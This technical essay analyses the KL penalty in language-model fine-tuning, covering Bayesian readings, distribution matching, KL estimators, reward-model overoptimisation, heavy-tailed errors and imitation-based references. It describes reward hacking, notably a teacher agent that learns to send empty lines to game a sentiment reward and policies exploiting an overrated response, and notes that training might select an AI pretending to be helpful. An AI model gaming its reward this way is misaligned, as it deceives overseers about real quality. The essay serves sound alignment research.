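### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning as Bayesian inference and divide it into two tasks, modelling and inference, using terms from probabilistic programming. Modelling is choosing the distribution the model should have, and inference is finding a network or procedure that samples from it. Their view also covers both fine-tuning and methods that change how a model generates text without changing the model, but they consider the division between modelling and inference the more fundamental advantage.

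Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. Suppose a chatbot must never produce a curse word but should otherwise behave as before. The natural target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 1 if the response is free of curse words and 0 if it isn't. (The definition in their paper has the two values the wrong way round.) If A is the only one of the four responses that contains a curse, the target is the policy from the first section that drops A and doubles the probability of each other response. A reward of 1 for clean responses and 0 for cursing never quite reaches this target. A keeps a probability of 27% at β = 1 and about 0.005% at β = 0.1.

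Different methods can approximate the same target. Filtering discards any response that contains a curse and draws another. This needs no training and takes two draws on average here, but it becomes very slow when few responses pass. Fine-tuning does the computation in advance, during training. Comparing the two methods can show where a fault lies. If the filtered responses are bad, the developer has chosen the wrong target. If they are good but the trained model's responses are not, fine-tuning has failed to approximate the target.

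The curse-word target comes from generative distributional control, or GDC, a method that Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, developed for the model GPT-2. A developer states what should hold of the model's outputs on average, for instance that all of them concern sport and half of them mention a female character. Among the distributions that meet these requirements, GDC selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. With φ_i(y) = 1 if response y has feature i and 0 otherwise, the solution has the form

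p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σ_i w_i φ_i(y) )

or comes arbitrarily close to it. To find the weights w_i, Khalifa and colleagues draw samples from the original model, reweight them by the exponential, and adjust the weights until the averages come out right. If C and D are the responses that mention a woman, the reference model produces them 20% of the time. A weight of log 4 raises this to 50%, with 0.375 for C and 0.125 for D.

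They then train a network to minimise KL(p || π). This is the reverse of the divergence used in variational inference, because it averages under the target instead of the policy.

### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Korbak and colleagues use GDC in an argument they call a double dissociation, which shows that two things that normally occur together can each occur without the other. Maximising reward without minimising divergence makes text repetitive and less fluent, as researchers had found in translation, summarisation and several other tasks. GDC minimises divergence without maximising reward, and its results are comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They conclude that divergence minimisation explains why KL-penalised training succeeds, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

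GDC does not maximise a reward, although its update has the same form as the policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning step that raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two updates and showed that GDC has P(y)/π(y) in place of the reward, where P is the target before normalisation and π is the policy. The average of P(y)/π(y) under π is ΣP(y) = Z for any policy that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximise.

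The same comparison shows that GDC can use a technique from reinforcement learning. GDC's updates are noisy, as policy gradients are, and policy-gradient methods usually reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Using Z as the baseline in GDC improved constraint satisfaction, stability with small batches and sample efficiency.

The conclusion about frameworks is harder to accept. GDC avoids reward maximisation but still relies on preferences, which enter through b(y) or the weights. In the example with the 50% requirement, the weight of log 4 on each response that mentions a woman is effectively a reward, since KL-penalised reinforcement learning with that reward at β = 1 has the same optimum. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls distribution matching strictly more general than RLHF. This is true of specification, because a 50% quota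 is easy to state as a constraint and hard to guess as a reward. But distribution matching hardly widens the range of possible targets, since any policy with the same support as the reference model is already optimal for its implied reward, and hard constraints are limits of such optima.

Newer evidence also suggests that removing the penalty need not ruin a model. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs scored best with no KL penalty. These scores measure accuracy, though, and a model can be accurate while giving much the same answer every time, which may or may not be a defect.

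The double dissociation is a good argument against explaining the variety of fine-tuned models by reward maximisation alone. Ortega and Braun would agree, since their decision-maker maximises utility minus an information cost. But the dissociation doesn't help us choose between their account and the Bayesian one, because both describe the same objective.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning a predictor

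The Bayesian reading has influenced AI safety research. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suppose that a pre-trained language model is a predictor of the world, which infers hidden facts, such as who is writing and in what circumstances, and predicts what text would result and end up in the training data. A prompt conditions this predictor on a particular text having appeared. A reward could express conditions that are too indirect for a prompt, such as "some text that meets the following criteria".

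In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the required assumption the RLHF conditioning hypothesis: that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned in some particular way rather than, for example, an agent with its own goals. If the equivalence with Bayesian inference held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether the equivalence does hold. Models tuned by reinforcement learning often settle on one high-reward pattern and ignore others that are equally good, which the exact posterior would not do.

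Suppose the reference model imitates careful and careless authors equally often. Careful authors give A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and careless authors give A 70% of the time and B 30%. Averaging the two gives the reference probabilities used earlier. Tilting at β = 1 raises the inferred probability that the author is careful from 50% to 78%.

But the reward depends only on the text. If the better responses came from authors who were good at impressing the rater, the tilted probabilities would be the same, but we would have selected for that skill instead. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a reward for helpfulness might select either "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". A network could also match the tilted probabilities without inferring anything about authors.

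### Where does the likelihood come from?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a likelihood is a claim that could be wrong. A doctor who updates on a positive test needs to know how often sick and healthy people test positive, and can measure both rates. With the KL penalty, nobody observes O = 1. The developer assumes it and chooses exp(r/β) as its probability because this gives the desired formula.

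So the likelihood adds nothing to the reward except a choice of scale.

No evidence determines the choice of β. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same observation had occurred twice independently. A reader of the online post by Hubinger and colleagues asked in a comment whether penalties in practice are so weak that training resembles an update on a dataset containing each example 50 times. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues themselves describe β as lacking a clear meaning.

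Training on problems with checkable answers illustrates the difficulty. Shah and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one, and try values of β from 0.05 to 1. Read as a likelihood, this reward describes a checker that always passes correct answers and passes wrong ones with probability exp(−1/β). Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the share of wrong answers this imagined checker passes from 37% to less than one in 20,000, even though the real checker stays the same.

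The best reply is to choose rewards that are log-probabilities of a real event. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. Preference data can also supply such a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response y to a fixed benchmark response with reward 1 is σ(r(y) − 1), which is 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 for responses A to D. Using the logarithm of this probability as the reward at β = 1 gives a posterior of 0.307, 0.342, 0.250 and 0.101. This is the reference model's distribution over responses, given that a rater prefers the response to the benchmark. D becomes twice as probable as it was under the reference model, whereas tilting by the raw reward made it almost six times as probable.

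With such a reward, a developer can test the likelihood by counting how often raters prefer each kind of response. β also gains a meaning, since setting β = 0.5 amounts to conditioning on two raters independently preferring the response. This answers the objection that the likelihood and β are arbitrary, but only for developers who build their rewards this way. Exponentiating an ordinary reward model's score directly does not give the probability of any such event.

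Conditioning on approval doesn't ensure that an answer is true, either. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer, correctly conditioning on their preference makes that answer more probable. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a camera in a vault. One can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. Korbak describes the evidence as evidence about human preferences, which is the more defensible claim. Even then, someone has to decide whose preferences count. In two RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

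### When training follows a different objective

Even when the developer has chosen a good target, training can move the model toward something else. Shah and colleagues show that this happens in common software because of how it estimates the KL penalty.

K1 and K3 are two estimators of the KL divergence. For each sampled token, K1 is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. For the tilted policy at β = 1, treating each response as one token, K1 is −1.232 for response A and 1.768 for response D, while K3 is 1.196 for A and 0.939 for D. Both average to the true divergence, 0.531, over the policy's own responses. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

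Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest. Changing the parameters changes both the estimate for any given response and which responses the policy produces. Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. For K1 the first effect averages to zero, so using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss gives no penalty on average.

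| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result in training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | That of KL(π \|\| π_ref), as intended | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The intended one minus that of a token-level KL(π_ref \|\| π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of a token-level KL(π_ref \|\| π) | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

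K3 in the loss matters most in practice because GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses it. It penalises divergence in the reverse order, averaged at each token under the reference model. In the four-response example with β = 1, training with K3 in the loss settles at probabilities of 0.162, 0.144, 0.138 and 0.557 for A, B, C and D, whereas the posterior gives D only 0.293. The resulting policy scores 1.047 on the stated objective, below the maximum of 1.232.

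Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on maths and 4% on science. The two methods have provably different gradients, but it is less clear why their scores differ. The same β sets a different strength of penalty for the two methods, and additional measurements of entropy and divergence did not explain the gap.

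Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in their tests these versions also did better than K3 in the loss. The gradient is correct only if the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs often update the model on responses from a slightly older version, in which case none of the four arrangements in the table gives the exact gradient of the stated objective. Even so, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilised such training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

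## The KL penalty as a guard against a faulty reward

Training can follow its objective exactly and still make a model worse, because the reward is a proxy for what people want. Suppose that in the four-response example D earns its reward of 3 by exploiting an error in the reward model, and people would value it at 0. The true values of A to D are then 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model's true average is 0.600. The tilted policy raises this average to 0.644 at β = 10 and to 0.884, close to the peak, at β = 1. The true average falls to 0.598 at β = 0.5 and to nearly zero at β = 0.1, where the policy almost always answers D. The proxy average rises throughout, from 0.75 to 3. Researchers call the decline in the true average overoptimisation.

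Practitioners usually justify the KL penalty as a guard against a faulty reward. A reward model learns from rated texts, often written by the reference model, and its scores are most reliable on similar text. The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to those texts. This justification doesn't depend on deliberation being limited or on treating the reference model as a prior.

### Staying where the reward is valid

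Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise articles. Their reward model learned from people's choices of the best of four texts. They used the KL penalty to keep the output varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself. Raters judged only style, and the researchers deliberately left coherence and relevance out of the reward, relying on the penalty to preserve these qualities by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

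"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own outputs, which gives β a consistent scale. Runs with the same β but different random seeds still sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model. For some experiments, the paper therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it, raising β by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close.

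A developer can also extend the range of outputs for which the reward is valid. Ziegler and colleagues did this by collecting new ratings of the policy's current outputs during training and retraining the reward model 19 times. On one of the two summarisation datasets, raters preferred the resulting policy in 71% of comparisons with one trained without new ratings, but in the style tasks the new ratings made no clear difference. Neither the KL penalty nor new ratings correct mistakes in how raters judge outputs. The summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

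### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring how true reward changes during training would require human ratings at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

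They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n by the formula they used, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b as constants fitted to each set-up, the gold score followed

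best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score well at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

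Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so the risk at a given KL divergence depends on the method.

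Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable extra gold reward. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. They did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

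The extra proxy reward is expected, because the tilted policy has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. The objective does not ensure that the true reward rises too. In the example with the faulty D, the policy that only drops A has a divergence of 0.693 nats, a proxy average of 1.5 and a true average of 1.2. The tilted policy with the same divergence has a higher proxy average, 1.91, but a lower true average, 0.87, because it puts more probability on D.

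*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these results too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the overoptimisation. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount without finding an explicit law.

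According to a reply in the forum thread *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the team used KL as the horizontal axis mostly because earlier work had.

### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Suppose the proxy reward is r = v + ε, where v is the true utility of a response and ε is the error. If v and ε are independent and normally distributed, part of any gain in proxy reward is, on average, a gain in true utility. If their variances are equal, that part is half. Gao and colleagues derive this result and note that it cannot explain a falling gold score.

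*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. (Goodhart's law is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) The error ε is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential as t grows, so that exp(st) P(ε > t) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Incomes and financial returns are familiar examples of heavy-tailed quantities.

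The argument begins with the price of making a rare event less rare. Take a set of responses with total probability p under the reference model, raise their total to δ, and scale down everything else in proportion. The divergence is

δ log(δ/p) + (1 − δ) log[(1 − δ)/(1 − p)]

When δ is small, the second term is close to −δ, so the penalty is roughly δ log(δ/p) nats. The penalty depends on the rarity of the responses only through the logarithm, which is multiplied by the small number δ.

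Now let the set contain every response whose error exceeds t, and choose δ = c/t for some fixed c. These responses have probability c/t and each contributes more than t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The divergence is at most (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of an error above t. If the error is heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The table gives the exact divergence for c = 10.

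| Reference probability of an error above t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, t⁻³ | 1.06 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ | 9.7 nats | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Normal tail | 500 nats | 5,000 nats | 50,000 nats |

Since c can be any number, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a divergence as close to zero as we like. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility v is not heavy-tailed, its average under such policies approaches its average under the reference model as the divergence approaches zero. So the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, except that it very occasionally produces a response that the reward model vastly overrates.

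To extend the result to a language model, one can multiply the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy then equals the divergence between their reward distributions, and ordinary next-token probabilities can reproduce the new policy.

A larger β does not help. For any t, the partition function satisfies

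Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)] ≥ exp(t/β) P(r > t)

and if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the right-hand side goes to infinity with t, whatever the value of β. Z is therefore infinite. Dividing by it gives no distribution, so the tilted policy does not exist, and for every policy there is another with a higher value of J. In the decision-theoretic reading, β log Z is the sure reward that an agent would accept in place of the prompt, and here no finite reward would be enough.

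Strictly speaking, this cannot happen to a real model, because a limit on length leaves finitely many responses, so the reward has a maximum and Z is finite. But a milder version of the problem can still occur. Suppose the reward model overrates a single response by 1,000, and the reference model gives that response a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. A policy with one nat of divergence from the reference model can produce it 2.2% of the time, which adds 22 to the policy's average proxy reward. If the other rewards are near zero, the tilted policy produces that response more than half the time at any β below 20.

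Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find the policies in their proof. Many other policies also have a very high proxy reward, some with a large KL divergence, and the training process determines which one results. They think the bad outcome is more likely when a developer holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Bounding the reward prevents that outcome but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

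### Which errors the penalty contains

The algebra of the tilted policy also shows when the penalty does protect against error. No policy can have a value above β log Z, whatever the reward function is. If we put the error ε in place of the reward, this becomes

E_π[ε] ≤ β KL(π || π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(ε/β)]

Subtracting the average error from the average proxy reward then gives a floor under the true utility:

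E_π[v] ≥ J(π) − β log E_ref[exp(ε/β)]

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised objective also maximises the floor. With the faulty D and β = 1, this term is 0.670 and the tilted policy has J = 1.232. The policy's true average must therefore be at least 0.562, and it is 0.884. If the error is heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the bound gives no floor.

The last term is zero or less only if errors above t have a reference probability of at most exp(−t/β), so β is roughly the amount by which the proxy might overrate a response for each nat of its rarity under the reference model. This meaning of β is unrelated to effort, so a developer who expects large errors in unusual text should choose a large β even if computing time is free.

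When the error is independent of the true utility and Z is finite, the penalty is hardly needed. The factor exp(r/β) is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(ε/β), so the tilt changes the distribution of v exactly as it would if the reward were accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this setting, if utility has no upper limit and neither the utility nor the error is heavy-tailed, true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero.

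Independence is a strong assumption, and it cannot be weakened to requiring only that the error average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, utility is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then selects almost entirely for error, and utility stops growing. They give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favours the top of that interval. They also show that heavy-tailed error causes the same failure when one selects only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Such selection is a form of conditioning, as Bayesian inference is, so interpreting the penalty as Bayesian inference does not avoid the problem.

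Kwa and colleagues tested whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

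They infer the tails of the error from this evidence about the tails of the reward, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. If they are right that the error is light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. They suggest that errors and true utility are not independent, so the features a reward model scores too highly tend to be ones people dislike.

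Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, also bound the damage, starting from the reward model's accuracy on its own training data. Let L be its mean squared error there. If the reward model learned from the reference model's responses to the same kinds of prompts, the average error under the new policy is at most

√L × √( E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] )

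The second factor measures how far the policy has moved, but it averages the squared probability ratio, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. For the tilted policy at β = 1, the factor is 1.63, so a typical error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses can become an average error of at most 0.163. The other policy produces, 2.2% of the time, a response that has probability e⁻⁵⁰ under the reference model. Its KL divergence is only one nat, but its factor is about 1.6 billion, so a small KL divergence does not guarantee a useful bound.

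The factor belongs to the χ² divergence, which other researchers have proposed using instead of KL in preference training for a similar reason. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the claimed benefit.

Tang and colleagues also consider the common shortcut of limiting the log-ratio of each sampled response to a range from −τ to τ. This reduces noise, but it also caps the penalty on any single response at βτ. The cap affects the responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The resulting error does not shrink with more data, so they recommend raising τ as the number of samples grows.

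### When the reference is only an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference model is harmless. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They argue that we trust the behaviour of certain people, and that the reference model only predicts this behaviour. Suppose those people never take some action and the model takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the model is 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, and a policy that takes the action every time has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the model.

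Cohen and colleagues show why more training data need not remove such stray probabilities, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave, gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, and updates by Bayes' rule. This procedure, known as Solomonoff induction, is a standard model of perfectly careful prediction, though no computer can run it.

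Any hypothesis about the people has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, after which the people start maximising the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both hypotheses predict the data before the event equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Once the event occurs, the imitator gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, and a policy can adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 30, the divergence totals about 21 nats over the rest of the agent's life, however harmless the people were.

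Extra training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a KL limit tight enough to prevent near-maximal reward can hardly be relaxed as the data grow. They don't attribute this to the choice of KL. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves regardless of where it goes, would be worse, because the policy would move as much probability as the limit allowed to reward-maximising actions even if the reference were perfect.

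The researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, which was either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn. They therefore built a policy whose total KL divergence from the reference model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

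The agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty lines. The student tended to reply with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its KL allowance early in the conversation to establish this pattern. After that, the reference model also gave empty lines a high probability, so continuing the pattern added little KL divergence. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

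A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model does in only one conversation in 22,000, even though the limit averages just 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 consists of such silence, so the agent's behaviour has probably moved further from people's than from the model's. They advise developers to watch the total divergence, since a policy can incur the penalty once for a change that lasts. The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with little divergence. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and silence is a mild failure.

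Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses about the people's behavior that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the people. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks for help.

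The previous section's example of careful and careless authors, in which only the careful ones ever give C or D, shows the difference. If the imitator does not know which kind of author it is copying, a Bayesian average gives D a probability of 0.05. The pessimistic imitator gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each, never gives C or D, and asks for help the other 40% of the time. It avoids a faulty D, but it also loses C, which may be the best response available. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time in their setting, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language.

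### A uniform default

If the penalty worked merely by keeping a policy from becoming too concentrated, any default with enough variety would do. Entropy, the average of −log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For N possible responses,

KL(π || uniform) = log N − entropy of π

An entropy bonus is therefore the same as a KL penalty towards a default that gives every response equal probability. In the example with the faulty reward for D, tilting this uniform default at β = 1 gives D a probability of 0.644 and lowers the true average from 0.750 to 0.561. Tilting the original reference model instead raises the true average and gives D less than half that probability, because D is rare under the reference model.

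Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty by training two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For the 1-billion-parameter model, every run with an entropy bonus overoptimised at a learning rate where KL-penalised training did well. At a tenth of that rate, the good runs beat the reference summaries 50–55% of the time, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with the bonus set to zero reached about 50%, so the bonus explains little of the improvement. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, none of the runs with an entropy bonus improved on the starting model, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong.

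The comparison is imperfect because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by response length, so it is not exactly a penalty towards a uniform distribution over responses, and because they used two small models and one dataset. Still, the direction of the result makes sense for language, where almost every string of tokens is gibberish and a uniform default pulls the policy towards gibberish.

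A reference model is not a reliable safeguard, either. In the same experiments, small changes to the KL coefficient could turn a good run into an overoptimised one, and the right value differed between models. SimPO, a method related to DPO, has no reference model and still works well on fixed sets of preference pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and a required margin between good and bad responses provide some of the protection that a reference model would. That protection is missing when the policy learns from its own new outputs.

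### What the theory of bounded decisions leaves out

Ortega and Braun's decision-maker takes its utility as correct, so lowering β always raises its expected utility or leaves it unchanged. With a faulty reward, lowering β can do harm, as the peak near β = 1 in the example shows. A developer who took the theory literally would lower β whenever computing became cheaper. On the practitioners' view, a better reward model is a reason to lower β, but cheaper computing is not.

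The two views can also require different reference models. The default policy is the model the agent starts from, whereas a guard against reward error should keep the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and that text may have come from several other models. Developers commonly train the reward model on the starting model's own outputs, in which case the same reference serves both purposes and the difference is easy to miss.

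One could extend the theory by making the utility uncertain and treating the proxy as evidence about it. The agent would then have a reason for caution, but only because of a new assumption about how the proxy fails. The conditions on information costs that lead to the KL term don't account for errors in the utility. They also don't require the default policy to be good. Ziegler and colleagues, however, relied on their reference model for coherence that the reward did not measure, and Cohen and colleagues want a reference model that rules out whatever trustworthy people would never do.

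## The case for optimising the default policy

Ortega and Braun's theory, as described so far, takes the default policy as given. But a decision-maker that faces many situations incurs a penalty in each, and the total depends on the default. In *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) therefore choose the default that gives the highest average free energy. This default is the decision-maker's own behaviour, averaged over the situations it meets.

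### The best default for a given policy

Suppose input x arrives with probability p(x) and the policy responds with y with probability π(y | x). Let q be any single default that serves for all inputs, and let m be the policy's marginal, the overall frequency of each response:

m(y) = Σ_x p(x) π(y | x)

To compare q with m, multiply and divide by m(y) inside the logarithm of the KL divergence. The average penalty per unit of β splits in two:

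E_x KL(π(· | x) || q) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / m(y)] + Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) log [m(y) / q(y)]

The logarithm in the last term does not involve x, so we can sum over x first, which turns p(x) π(y | x) into m(y). What remains is KL(m || q). The other term is the mutual information I(X; Y), the number of nats that the response carries, on average, about the input. So

E_x KL(π(· | x) || q) = I(X; Y) + KL(m || q)

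Only KL(m || q) depends on the default, and it is zero when q = m and positive otherwise. Whatever the policy, then, its best default is its own marginal, the optimised marginal prior. With that default the objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β I(X; Y)

The penalty now applies only when a policy treats inputs differently. A policy that responds to every input in the same way has zero mutual information between inputs and responses, so it incurs no penalty, however odd its responses are.

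The same problem appears in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. When a channel carries too few nats to transmit a whole message, the theory describes how to drop the detail that matters least. In fine-tuning, the input is the message, the response is what the channel delivers, and the reward measures how well the response suits the input.

The policy and the default now depend on each other, because the policy is a tilted version of the default and the default is the policy's average over inputs. To solve for both, Genewein and colleagues start with a default that gives every useful response some probability, compute the tilted policy for each input, average those policies into a new default, and repeat. For single decisions, this converges to the best policy and default.

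As the first section showed, each prompt is a separate problem when the reference model is fixed. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, point out that optimising the default ends this independence, because the optimal default is the policy's marginal distribution, which depends on what the policy does on every input. A response that suits a common input becomes frequent in the default, which lowers the penalty for using it on any other input. The penalty rises for responses that suit only rare inputs.

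### Two kinds of user

Suppose two kinds of user send the same prompt. A-users reward response A with 1 and response B with 0, and B-users do the reverse. The model's responses can depend on the kind of user, perhaps inferred from earlier in the conversation, but the default is the same for both. If the default gives A probability q, then at β = 1 the maximum value of the objective is log(1 + q(e − 1)) for an A-user and log(e − q(e − 1)) for a B-user.

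When the two kinds of user are equally common, the best default is 50/50 and the average value is 0.620. With a fixed default of 80/20 in favour of A, the average value is 0.580. The resulting policy diverges from this default by 0.080 nats on average, of which 0.074 are mutual information and only 0.006 come from the mismatch between the default and the marginal. Most of the lost value is lost reward, because the policy gives B-users what they want less often.

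Now suppose that 80% of users are A-users. The average value keeps rising until q = 1, so the best default always gives A, rather than giving it 80% of the time. B then has a default probability of zero, which tilting cannot raise, so B-users always get A too.

| Default (A/B) | Value, half A-users | Value, 80% A-users | Mean reward, 80% A-users | How often B-users get B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.731 | 73% |
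| 80/20 | 0.580 | 0.751 | 0.814 | 40% |
| 100/0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | never |

If A-users make up a share s of the total, and at least half, the best default gives A a probability of

q = (s(e + 1) − 1) / (e − 1)

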